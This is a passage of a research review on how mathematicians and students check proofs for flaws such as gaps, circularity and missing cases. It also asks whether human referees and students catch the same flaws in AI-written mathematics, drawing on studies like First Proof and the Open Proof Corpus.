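- The gap argument writes n² = 3x, rewrites this as n · n = 3x, and concludes that 3 divides n. The missing warrant is that a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors.
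- The circular argument says that n² is a multiple of 3, "then n = 3m", which is the theorem itself. It goes on to show that (3m)² is a multiple of 3.

Selden and Selden call the last one "The Converse", because it shows that n² is a multiple of 3 whenever n is. They also point out that n = 3m doesn't follow from the line before it unless one applies the theorem being proved.

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber gave these four arguments and four harder ones from number theory to eight research mathematicians at a regional university in the southern United States. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock gave the first four to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University in England, along with an argument about logarithms and one of Weber's harder arguments, about primes.

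The primes argument is meant to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4. If there were only finitely many, their product plus 4 would also leave remainder 1, and none of them would divide it. The contradiction depends on the claim that every number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1. That is false, since 9 = 3 × 3. The argument fails on the first example, where 5 is the only prime in the list and the new number is 5 + 4 = 9. The false claim closely resembles the true one that every number with remainder 3 has a prime factor with remainder 3.

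The table shows how many readers rejected each argument. Selden and Selden recorded several verdicts during each interview, so their column gives the first and the last. A blank cell means the study didn't test that flaw.

| Flaw | Argument | Mathematicians, Inglis and Alcock (12) | Mathematicians, Weber (8) | Students, Inglis and Alcock (18) | Students, Selden and Selden (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
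| Unproved claim, true | Gap | 7 (58%) | 5 (63%) | 14 (78%) | 4, then 6 |
| Unproved claim, false | Primes | 12 (100%) | 8 (100%) | 10 (56%) | |
| Missing case | None | | | | |
| Circular argument | Circular | 12 (100%) | 8 (100%) | 7 (39%) | 2, then 7 |
| Error spread over several steps | None | | | | |
| Right answer, invalid reasoning | None | | | | |
| Several errors at once | Muddled | 12 (100%) | 8 (100%) | 9 (50%) | 4, then 5 |
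| Disputed | Logarithm | 6 (50%) | | 7 (39%) | |
| None intended | Contradiction | 5 (42%) | 1 (13%) | 7 (39%) | 0, then 0 |

Each flaw appears in only one argument, so a difference between rows may come from the argument's wording rather than the kind of flaw. The samples are also small. All 20 mathematicians in the two studies rejected the circular argument, but the true share of mathematicians who would miss it could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

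### What students accept

Inglis and Alcock's students did little better than guessing. They rejected the three flawed arguments (muddled, circular and primes) 26 times out of 54 (48%), and 11 of the 18 students accepted the sound one, a proof by contradiction (61%). These rates average to a balanced accuracy of about 55%. The same calculation gives 79% for the mathematicians, who caught all three flawed arguments but often rejected the sound one. Inglis and Alcock don't score their readers this way, because they regard the validity of the other three arguments as debatable.

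The students did best on the gap argument. 78% of them rejected it, compared with 58% of mathematicians, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Mathematicians may have accepted it more often because they know the theorem that fills the gap, just as a capable model can supply a missing justification. A student who doesn't know the theorem sees only an unexplained jump from n · n = 3x to "3 divides n".

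However, a reader can reject a flawed proof without finding the flaw. Weber reports that in an earlier study with Lara Alcock, 13 mathematics majors read a flawed proof in real analysis. Six (46%) rejected it, but only two (15%) did so for a legitimate mathematical reason. Most of the readers in Loughborough didn't explain their verdicts aloud, so we don't know how many of the 14 students who rejected the gap argument had noticed the gap.

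The circular argument has a similar complication, because in Selden and Selden's printed version the last line has m instead of n as the multiple of 3. Inglis and Alcock's version has the same slip, so some students may have rejected the argument because of the wrong letter, without noticing the circularity. Weber's printed version correctly has n, and all eight mathematicians in his study still rejected the argument.

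One of Selden and Selden's students, KC, first said that the circular argument was a proof. She changed her mind after several questions from the interviewer and half a minute of silent thought. She first objected that the argument had shown something about m instead of n. She noticed that it should have started from n² = 3m only when the interviewer asked where m came from. Another student said that she liked the circular argument and could "see it better than the rest". Selden and Selden found that students often relied on this feeling of understanding when they judged a proof.

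The eight students were a whole class in the transition course, and their instructor interviewed them. Of their 32 first verdicts, 15 were right, 8 were wrong and 9 were "unsure". Selden and Selden compare this with guessing. Excluding the "unsure" verdicts, the students were right in 15 of 23 cases (65%), but tossing a coin would get at least 15 right about one time in ten.

By the end of the interviews, 26 of the 32 verdicts were right. The students had read all four arguments twice by then, and the interviewer no longer accepted "unsure". She never said whether an argument was a proof, but she asked questions and explained some conventions, for example that one letter cannot stand for two numbers in the same part of a proof. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from rereading and how much from her help. Verdicts on the circular argument improved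 most, from two correct to seven.

Most of the errors the students noticed were local. In the muddled argument, five of them objected to notation such as n² = 9n², where n has two meanings. The change of meaning is easy to spot here because both meanings appear in the same equation. Few students commented on the structure of an argument. Only two said that the circular argument had proved the converse, and they were the only two who had proved the theorem themselves earlier in the interview.

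A proof's appearance can also affect how people judge it. Weber reviews research by Martin and Harel in which future primary school teachers accepted flawed arguments in the traditional two-column format, but not valid proofs written as paragraphs. Inglis and Alcock cite work by Healy and Hoyles in which school students expected teachers to give the best marks to algebraic arguments, even nonsensical ones.

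### Where readers look

Selden and Selden suspected that students concentrate on formulas and neglect the logic that connects them. Inglis and Alcock tested this by recording readers' eye movements with cameras hidden in the computer screen. Readers worked alone and took as long as they liked. Mathematicians' and students' total reading times didn't differ significantly.

Students spent 55% of their time looking at formulas, compared with 45% for mathematicians. Both groups looked at formulas for similar lengths of time across the six arguments, 370 seconds for students and 349 for mathematicians. But mathematicians spent longer on the words in between, roughly 425 seconds compared with 300 for students, as calculated from these percentages.

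This could explain why students had trouble with the circular argument. Its main algebra, n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²), is correct. The mistake is the word "then" before n = 3m, which presents the conclusion as if it followed from the hypothesis. A reader who checks only the formulas will find nothing wrong until the last line. But the eye-tracking study doesn't compare individual students' eye movements with their verdicts, so it doesn't show that students who read the words more carefully caught more flaws.

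Mathematicians also moved between lines more often, about 79 times per argument compared with 53 for students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for unstated warrants. To test this, they counted how often readers of the primes argument went from a line back to the previous one and then returned. They compared lines that needed a warrant with lines that didn't, such as one that only defines a number. Mathematicians made 14.9 more of these movements where a warrant was needed, and students made 5.0 more.

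That comparison is weaker than it looks, because some or all of the gap between the groups could come from mathematicians looking back more often everywhere. Six of the eight transitions between lines needed a warrant, and the figures appear to be totals. A reader who looked back three times at every transition would look back 18 times at the six that needed a warrant and 6 times at the two that didn't, a difference of 12, without paying any special attention to warrants. A reader who looked back once at every transition would show a difference of 4.

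Looking back one line is a good way to notice an unproved claim. It also works for the circular argument, where the conclusion appears right after the hypothesis. It would help less with circular reasoning that runs through distant lines or a cited lemma, but none of these arguments contains that kind.

### Do mathematicians check the structure first?

In Weber's study, the mathematicians thought aloud as they read. Seven of the eight first worked out what kind of proof they were reading and whether its assumptions were legitimate, then checked individual lines. One rejected the circular argument at its second line because "you're assuming the conclusion", and did not need to check the algebra that followed.

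Several of the mathematicians also said that they look over a whole proof before going into the details, but the eye movements recorded in Loughborough don't support this. On average, Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians first looked at the last line after half of their reading time had passed, and the figure was the same for the proof by contradiction, which has two cases. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements didn't match what she described.

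Inglis and Alcock suggest three explanations. The mathematicians may have been describing how they read to understand a proof instead of how they check one, the arguments may have been too short to need an overview, or the mathematicians may be wrong about their own habits. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, because a reader can often identify the method of a short proof from its opening lines and so can check its structure without skipping ahead to the end.

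The longer a proof is, the more steps a reader can leave unchecked by judging it on structure alone. One of the nine mathematicians that Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed said that he doesn't always check every step, even as a referee. He asks whether the theorem is likely to be true, looks for the main idea and considers whether it would work. The primes argument could pass such a reading in a long paper, because its theorem is true and the idea of multiplying a list of primes and adding a small number goes back to Euclid. All 20 mathematicians who read the argument found the false claim, but they had only nine lines to check.

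Some mathematicians don't check published proofs at all. Two of the nine said they assume a proof in a journal is correct, and all nine said they read proofs mainly or partly for ideas they can use. Forty German mathematicians said in an online survey (Dreher and Heinze, 2018) that they frequently accept a theorem if its proof appeared long ago and nothing has contradicted it since. Professors seemed to rely on journals and colleagues less often than PhD students did.

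This trust may be reasonable for theorems even when individual proofs contain mistakes. Weber and Mejia-Ramos cite mathematicians' estimates that half of published proofs contain logical errors, although most of the theorems are true. These estimates don't come from a systematic check.

### How mathematicians decide that a step is sound

Weber counted 225 occasions on which a mathematician read a claim that they could reasonably judge. They accepted 122 of the claims immediately and without comment, rejected 20, and couldn't decide about 6. In the other 77 cases, they were unsure at first but went on to accept the claim:

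| What persuaded them | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| An informal argument | 33 |
| A proof of the step | 15 |
| An example that showed why the claim holds in general | 7 |
| A failed search for a counterexample | 6 |
| A pattern in several examples | 4 |
| A single example | 2 |
| Other reasons | 10 |

In 12 of the 77 cases, mathematicians accepted a general claim because it worked in the examples they tried. One of the harder arguments includes the claim that if a is even, then 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8. A mathematician calculated that 3² + 1 = 10, said that it seemed fine and moved on. The claim is true because 3² leaves remainder 1, so every even power of 3 does too, but checking one example doesn't prove it.

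Another mathematician tested a formula about the divisors of n with n = 8, although the argument had already assumed that n leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The example still helped him see that divisors come in pairs, one below the square root of n and one above, which is a general reason that also applied to the numbers in the argument.

Checking examples worked for these mathematicians partly because the claims they tested were true. Trying small numbers would also have persuaded them of the false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime. Weber suggests that mathematicians may see how to turn an example into a proof without doing it, or may settle for being fairly confident. We can't tell from his study which they did, because he didn't ask how certain they were.

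How the mathematicians checked a proof also depended on the field, and unfamiliarity could make them either stricter or more trusting. One analyst said he trusts his intuition in analysis but checks every step in a field he doesn't know well, such as number theory. A specialist in combinatorics said that in an unfamiliar field he would probably just believe a published proof.

### What mathematicians dispute

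Mathematicians can disagree about an argument even when none of them has missed a flaw. All eight of Weber's mathematicians noticed that the gap argument relied on an unstated theorem about primes, but they disagreed about whether a student could use that theorem without mentioning it. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it, and one said it depended on what the class had already proved. One of those who rejected it pointed out that the exercise would be silly if the students already knew the theorem.

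Inglis and Alcock's seven-to-five split on the same argument may have a similar explanation. The 58% in the table doesn't measure how often mathematicians notice gaps, because some of the other 42% may have seen the gap, filled it in, and decided it was harmless.

Six of Weber's eight mathematicians also said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's, generally expecting the student to justify more. Four said they would be quicker to assume that a strange step was wrong if a student had written it. The mathematicians in both studies knew that students had written the four arguments about multiples of 3. This could help explain why five of the 12 in Loughborough rejected the proof by contradiction. One of them complained that it had most of the ingredients of a proof but in the wrong order.

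The logarithm argument divided the mathematicians equally. It tries to show that the integral of 1/x is ln x + c. The usual rule for integrating powers of x fails for x⁻¹, so the argument uses the rule for xᵏ and lets k tend to −1. After adjusting the constant, the integral of xᵏ is y + c, where

y = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (k + 1)

With n = 1/(k + 1), this rearranges to x = (1 + y/n)ⁿ. As k tends to −1, n grows without limit. The argument is that (1 + y/n)ⁿ tends to eʸ, so y tends to ln x.

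One mathematician objected that the argument uses eʸ and the logarithm without defining them. Many courses define ln x as an integral of 1/x, which would make the theorem true by definition. Whether the proof is circular depends on the course's definitions, as with the limit of sin x / x. Another mathematician thought the argument was probably valid but had many hidden assumptions.

A strict checker could add that y changes with n. For x = 2, y is about 0.718 when n = 10 and about 0.696 when n = 100. The familiar limit of (1 + y/n)ⁿ applies to a fixed y, so the proof needs a reason why it still works when y varies. This resembles an error spread over several steps, because the definition of y and the use of the limit each look fine separately. It can be fixed, since y tends to ln 2, about 0.693. The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that the limit of the integrals is the integral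 of the limit.

Inglis and Alcock consider two explanations for the disagreements. Some mathematicians may have missed problems that others saw, in which case they should quickly agree once they discuss the argument. Or mathematicians may have different standards for what a proof can leave out.

A larger study provides some evidence for the second explanation. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who accepted it then saw an objection that other mathematicians had raised, and most kept their verdict. If they had merely overlooked the problem, more would probably have changed their minds.

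That isn't conclusive, because people may defend a verdict after giving it. Those who rejected the argument were also more confident than those who accepted it. This fits either explanation, since someone who has found a specific objection has more reason to be confident than someone who has found nothing wrong.

Mathematicians seem to agree more about conventional proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that used a picture and one that used a computer, but there was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. They also recognized that many colleagues might not share their view of the unusual ones. The five rejections of the proof by contradiction may therefore reflect its awkward writing, or a small sample, more than mathematicians'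 standards in general.

### A missing case in the sound proof

The proof by contradiction leaves out n = 1 and n = 2, although none of these studies was designed to test whether readers notice a missing case. The proof contains the line "let 3k be a positive integer", so k must be at least 1, and the smallest numbers of the form 3k + 1 and 3k + 2 are 4 and 5.

The omission is harmless because the algebra also works for k = 0, and neither 1² nor 2² is a multiple of 3. It would therefore be acceptable under Petrov and colleagues' rules, but not under Pandit and colleagues'.

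Selden and Selden missed this in their own line-by-line analysis. They write that every positive integer has the form 3k, 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some positive integer k, which is not true of 1 and 2. In Weber's study, the one mathematician who rejected the proof objected to the awkward presentation of its first three lines. The missing values arise in those lines, but Weber doesn't mention them. So the rejections of this proof in the table don't measure how often readers catch a missing case.

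A few observations suggest how people check coverage when a proof openly divides into cases. One of Weber's mathematicians read the first line of the muddled argument, which deals with odd n², and immediately looked down the page to confirm that an even case followed. Three of Selden and Selden's students asked whether a proof could be split into odd and even cases at all. The interviewer told one of them that it could, as long as the cases covered everything.

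A reader checking a proof by cases has to confirm that each case is present and that it proves the theorem. The muddled argument has an odd case, but that case concludes only that n² is a multiple of 3, which it assumed at the start, and proves nothing about n. A reader who only confirmed that both cases were present would accept the division as complete and miss that the theorem is never proved for odd numbers.

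A proof by example is the most extreme kind of proof with missing cases, so research on such proofs provides indirect evidence about whether students notice missing cases. Weber and Mejia-Ramos review earlier work which found that students at all levels often find examples convincing. But Inglis and Alcock cite a 2010 study by Weber in which few successful undergraduates thought that examples could be a valid proof, while many accepted invalid deductive arguments. Students can find examples persuasive and still know that mathematicians don't accept them as proof. Knowing this would help them reject a proof that checks only n = 1, 2 and 3, but it wouldn't help them notice that a proof divides the numbers into general cases and leaves one out.

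### Can students learn to check better?

Inglis and Alcock suggest teaching students to explain each line to themselves as they read. For each line, a student would decide whether it needs a warrant, work out what the warrant could be, and judge whether that warrant is correct. This adapts self-explanation training, which encourages readers to state connections that a text leaves out.

Inglis and Alcock think that short training materials on how to explain a proof to yourself as you read could improve how students check proofs, but their own study didn't test this. The idea comes from research in other subjects. Michelene Chi and colleagues found that students who were better at solving physics problems had explained more to themselves while reading worked examples. They later asked school students to explain a biology text to themselves, and these students learned more than others who read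 the text twice. In a study by Ainsworth and Burcham, short training materials on self-explanation raised scores on a comprehension test by 30%.

Better comprehension may not lead to better checking. A student who finds an explanation for a sentence in a biology textbook has probably understood it, because the textbook is usually right. But a proof under review may be wrong, and a student who tries hard to explain a false step may invent a bad reason for it. The third part of the proposed method, judging the warrant, is meant to prevent this. In the primes argument, for instance, a student would have to ask why a number with remainder 1 must have a prime factor with remainder 1, and could then try 9, whose only prime factor is 3.

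The training would probably help most with unproved claims and circular arguments like "n² is a multiple of 3, then n = 3m", where the unsupported step is between two neighbouring lines. It would help less with missing cases, unless students also learned to list the cases the theorem requires.

Authors could make checking easier by using fewer symbols and stating more of the reasons that justify each step. Inglis and Alcock warn that this has drawbacks. Students still need practice with notation, and a proof that explains everything leaves the reader little to work out. The added detail may also distract stronger students, even if it helps weaker ones.

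## Do people catch the same flaws when a model wrote the argument?

Expert readers have found examples of all five flaws in model-written mathematics, but the studies below don't show how many flaws those readers missed. There is even less evidence about students, because the one study with undergraduates asked them to judge final answers, not arguments. None of these studies made a direct comparison by giving readers the same flaw in a human-written proof and a model-written one.

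### Why a model's flaws might be harder to notice

Student proofs often contain small slips that put a reader on guard, such as the wrong letter at the end of Selden and Selden's circular argument. A language model would probably write something tidier:

*Suppose n² is a multiple of 3, and write n = 3m for some integer m. Then n² = 9m² = 3(3m²), which is a multiple of 3, as required.*

The step "write n = 3m" still assumes the theorem, but nothing else looks wrong. If readers use slips to decide where to look, they should miss more flaws in model-written proofs. They could also miss fewer, because a tidy proof has fewer distractions from the real mistake.

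Readers also check a proof differently depending on what they know about its author. Half of the mathematicians in Weber's study said they would be quicker to suspect a strange step in a student's proof than in a colleague's. A model can write like an experienced mathematician and still make a beginner's mistake, so its style is a poor guide to how closely to check its work.

The amount of detail can mislead readers too. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), expert referees judged AI systems' solutions to research problems. They often found that a solution worked through the routine parts meticulously and glossed over the hardest steps. If, for example, the crucial step takes up 3 lines of a 300-line proof, a reader who gives every line equal time will spend only 1% of that time on it.

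Models may also sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong, although this was not always true in First Proof. Four of the 22 failed solutions included a statement that they were incomplete. A fifth began with the same statement but then continued largely as if the solution were complete.

These are all hypotheses about human readers. To test them, researchers would have to change one feature of a proof, such as its tidiness, while keeping the flaw the same.

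### Can students tell when a model's answer is wrong?

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether a model's explanation helps people judge its answer. They recruited 19 undergraduates and used 40 problems from MATH500, a set of competition problems at about American high-school level. Half of the models' answers were wrong.

Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight others with the model's full justification. They had at most four minutes for each judgement, couldn't use scratch paper or a calculator, and earned more if they were more accurate.

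The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. These percentages match 127 and 123 correct verdicts out of 152, a difference of four that could easily be due to chance. The justifications did not appear to help, but the study is too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

The reported accuracy combines students' judgments of right and wrong answers, which could hide a larger effect. If the justifications led students to accept eight more of the right answers and twelve more of the wrong ones, the number of correct judgments would also fall by four. We therefore can't tell whether the justifications persuaded students to accept wrong answers.

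These students were also better at the task than most students would be. To take part, they had to judge model-written solutions in a screening test and get at least four out of five competition problems right, plus an easier one. They could often work out the answer themselves, so the justification added little. Students who can't solve the problem have to rely more on the justification, so it might help or mislead them more.

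Most importantly, the students judged whether the final answer was right, so a student who accepted a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning was counted as correct. The study therefore doesn't measure how often students catch any of the five flaws.

Other research suggests that explanations may mislead people. Zhu and colleagues cite studies by Bansal and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues, and others that found explanations make people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not the system is right.

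In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues tried to make model-written solutions easier to check. They used a prover-verifier game, in which one model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. The solutions also became easier for human raters to check under a time limit. The study shows that training can change how easily people check a model's work, but it doesn't show which flaws they miss.

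### Do style, confidence and length matter?

Zhu and colleagues also examined features of the writing itself, using three language models instead of human raters. The models' verdicts agreed moderately well with the students', with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The results below are therefore only indirect evidence about people.

The researchers divided answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater had judged it correctly without a justification. They then measured how often the rater was correct after reading the justification, and averaged the four percentages. Random guessing would score 50%. These are the results for answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, to grade-school word problems:

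| Model's answer | Rater's verdict on the answer alone | Correct verdicts with the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 56.2% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 78.1% |
| Right | Rejected | 80.9% |
| Right | Accepted | 93.8% |
| Average | | 77.3% |

In the second row, the raters had correctly rejected every answer before they saw the justification. After seeing it, they accepted about 22% of those wrong answers. The justification may not explain all of this change, because the raters could reason in writing before they judged the bare answer but had to judge the answer with its justification immediately.

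Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style didn't reliably help. Zhu and colleagues tried numbered steps, more formal prose and simpler language. On the grade-school problems, all three styles lowered every model's average score. On the competition problems, the effects were small and mixed. However, they cite a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues in which more readable formats helped people find errors, so human readers may respond differently.

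Making the writing sound less certain also had little effect. The best approach typically raised the score by less than two percentage points. Adding doubt to every response worked at least as well as adding it only to those with the lowest model confidence, because that confidence was often a poor guide to whether the response was right.

Length had no consistent effect. On the competition problems, choosing the longest of five solutions raised the average score by 0.1 to 4.3 points, depending on the model that wrote them. The effect of choosing the shortest ranged from a 10.4-point drop to a 5.1-point gain.

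Changing the content of the justification worked better. In one method, a model compared a solution with alternative solutions to the same problem and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. This raised the average score by 2.4 to 8.3 points on the two sets of mathematics problems, mostly because the raters caught more wrong answers.

More capable models tended to score lower, and the decline was largest for wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training models to produce responses people prefer makes their mistakes look more convincing. If this also applies to human readers, errors in newer models' work could be rarer but harder to catch.

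### How often do expert graders agree?

The largest set of expert judgements is *The Open Proof Corpus*, which contains human grades for more than 5,000 model-written proofs. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (Henkel, 2025) reports a human baseline of 90.4% accuracy in judging these proofs, compared with 85.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on a single reading.

The "correct" verdicts in the corpus are themselves human grades, so the baseline in effect measures how often one person agrees with another. Suppose two graders each judge a proof correctly with probability a, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

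a² + (1 − a)²

If two graders make errors independently, 90.4% agreement would fit each being right about 95% of the time. The independence assumption is generous, because graders who both overlook the same subtle flaw still agree, which makes them look more accurate than they are.

Graders who are right 95% of the time might still miss more than 5% of the flawed proofs. According to Henkel, the graders judged 43% of the proofs correct, which leaves 57% flawed. If a grader's only mistakes were accepting flawed proofs, the grader would pass about 9% of them (5 out of 57).

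The graders also had help that an ordinary reader may not have. They saw a reference solution if one was available, and after the first several hundred proofs they also saw a summary of each proof generated by the model o4-mini. The summaries did not significantly change how often graders agreed. Graders could decline to judge a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise, so the baseline may leave out some of the hardest proofs to check.

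Agreement was similar in a smaller dataset of model-written competition proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* reports that five graders with experience of national olympiads or Putnam-level competitions marked the proofs out of seven. On the 40% of proofs that more than one person graded, the graders agreed over 90% of the time. They also had a marking scheme describing what a complete proof should contain.

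Agreement can be much lower on research-level work. Schmitt and colleagues' graders agreed on logic 66.7% of the time, which by the formula above corresponds to an accuracy of about 79% for each grader. Research questions may be harder to judge, but deciding whether to tick a box for faulty logic also leaves more room for disagreement than deciding whether a proof is correct overall.

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, expert graders often caught invalid reasoning behind correct answers. On problems with a final answer, the success rate of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30% when graders also required a valid proof, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by about 8%. We don't know how many other invalid solutions the graders accepted.

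### What referees found in research proofs

The second batch of First Proof came closer to ordinary peer review. Four AI systems wrote 39 solutions to ten research problems whose human solutions were not yet public. Thirty mathematicians expert in the relevant fields met at Harvard in June 2026 to referee them, with at least two referees per solution. The referees knew that AI systems had written the solutions, but not which system had written each one.

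Referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit for rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass. An error or gap called for only minor revisions if a mathematician in the field could certainly fix it without further review, and for major revisions if a referee would need to see the correction. A proof could therefore pass with a small mathematical error.

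The editors passed 17 solutions and failed 22, and their summaries describe no case of referees disagreeing on whether a solution should pass. A later study by Barkallah and colleagues supports this. They left out one system whose proofs had many errors, then kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, leaving 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones. The first three systems together also had 13 failed solutions. If the fourth was the one left out, as seems likely, the referees were unanimous on every failed solution by the other three.

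The failures included several kinds of flaw:

- **An unproved claim.** One solution about matroids (structures that generalize the idea of linear independence) was clear and readable, but its crucial step was a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. All of the referees rejected it.
- **A false claim with a citation.** A solution in probability theory relied on a lemma that does not seem to appear in the sources it cited. The referees constructed a counterexample to the lemma.
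- **A circular argument.** A solution in geometry quoted a theorem that was essentially the problem itself, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the person who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed.
- **A weaker theorem.** Another solution to the same geometry problem proved a different, easier result that follows from standard facts. The editors rejected it.

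Without the cited paper, a reader would have had trouble noticing that the theorem was fabricated, because the deduction from it was valid and a real theorem with that wording would have settled the problem immediately. The referees knew the field. They also seem to have had the human solution, since their reports compare several submissions with it, and this would have made a missing key idea easier to spot. However, they did not require the same approach, and all three referees accepted a solution in another field that used a new one.

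Abouzaid and colleagues describe one error as subtle for a non-expert. The problem was to determine whether an equation for a quantity that changes randomly over time has at most one invariant measure, a probability distribution that the process leaves unchanged. The solution needed a property to hold from every starting point, but the result it cited guarantees it only for *almost every* starting point, which allows exceptions with total probability zero.

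A proof that covers only almost every starting point can miss a second invariant distribution. For example, if two rooms have no door between them, a person who starts in one stays there forever. "Certainly in the first room" is then an invariant distribution, and so is "certainly in the second room". Under the first distribution, the second room has probability zero, so anything true of the first room is true almost everywhere, even if it is false in the second.

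The solution correctly identified this property as the key point but justified it with the misquoted result. Its conclusion, that there is at most one invariant measure, was correct. All three referees still rejected the solution, so here too experts caught invalid reasoning behind a right answer.

Some errors were visible without a line-by-line reading. One solution stated two inequalities about the side lengths of two four-dimensional boxes. A referee pointed out that multiplying every length by c multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so the inequalities can't hold for boxes of every size.

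These results come from one set of problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining them with First Proof's third batch, which used new problems and a different scoring system.

### Errors that only one referee reports

Two referees can reject the same proof but describe its flaws differently. For one solution about von Neumann algebras, a referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it. The other referee listed specific gaps, including a missing ingredient in a definition. The editors' summary doesn't show that the first referee missed those gaps, because a referee who has seen enough to fail a proof may not list every error.

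An objection raised by only one referee can also be mistaken. One referee found a step unclear in a solution about Möbius bands, but the step followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

The overlap between referees' lists could, in principle, give an estimate of how many errors they missed. Suppose one referee finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The first referee found 8 of the second's 10 errors, or 80%. If that is also the share of all errors that the first referee found, there are

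12 / 0.8 = 15

errors in total. Together the referees found 14 different errors, so they probably missed about one.

This method assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the referees work independently. If the proofs also contained five errors too subtle for either referee to see, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 15. The true total would be 20, and the first referee would have caught 60% of the errors instead of 80%. The estimate leaves out these subtle errors, which matter most here.

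Barkallah and colleagues have some of the data for such an estimate. They had GPT-5.5 merge the referees' reports into a list of 24 distinct errors and record which referees had raised each one. But the list covers only 13 flawed proofs, and the First Proof referees could ask one another to clarify mathematical points. The selection also left out many solutions that passed with minor revisions, where one referee might easily notice a small slip that another missed.

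### Why case reports don't give a catch rate

In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 reports from their own review project on the ten results OpenAI announced in August 2026, including the one on Connes's rigidity conjecture. They found no confirmed substantive error in any of the main results.

That outcome doesn't tell us how good the reviewers were, because it would be the same whether the proofs had no serious errors or the reviewers missed them all. OpenAI says its model also formalized the results in Lean, so there may have been few errors to find. Three of the ten results had only one report each, and some reports checked only parts of a proof.

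One disagreement in the reports resembles the mathematicians' split over the gap argument about multiples of 3. Two reviewers assessed a proof of an inequality in geometry, and neither confirmed an error. One asked for minor revisions, while the other asked for major revisions because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the verification as incomplete, which seems right, since a reviewer who can't follow a step hasn't determined whether it is flawed.

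In another case, a reviewer's objection was about the wrong formula. A condition in a proof about quantum games required the average probability of failure to be greater than a number δ. A bar over a symbol indicated failure, and automatic text extraction from the PDF removed the bar, which changed failure to success. If the average probability of failure is 5% and δ is 10%, for example, the real condition is false and the altered one is true. The objection made sense for the altered formula, but the reviewers withdrew it after they saw the typeset version.

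Readers can also accept a proof before anyone finds its errors. In the first round of First Proof, OpenAI initially considered one of its attempts likely to be correct, then reassessed it after criticism from experts and the wider community. A flawed proof can therefore look convincing at first, but we can't tell from a single case how often that happens. Measuring how often people catch such flaws would also require counting the ones nobody has found yet.

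### What researchers have measured for each flaw

The table summarizes the evidence from studies in which people checked mathematics that models wrote on their own:

| Flaw | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved claim presented as obvious | Not measured | Caught repeatedly in First Proof; no count of misses |
| Missing case | Not measured | Caught in some olympiad solutions; no count of misses |
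| Circular argument | Not measured | All three referees caught one example in First Proof; no catch rate |
| Error spread over several steps | Not measured | Individual examples only |
| Right answer, invalid reasoning | Not measured, since students judged only the answer | Caught often in competition problems; no count of misses |
| All errors together | 80.9% of verdicts on final answers were correct | About 90% agreement on competition proofs |

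The two percentages in the last row are not comparable. The students' figure is how often they correctly judged an answer to be right or wrong, while the experts' figure is how often two people gave a proof the same verdict.

The scores of the three volunteers in Song and colleagues' test come closest to showing how often people catch each kind of flaw, but the test used planted errors, and its categories only loosely match the five flaws. For example, a missing condition is not always a missing case.
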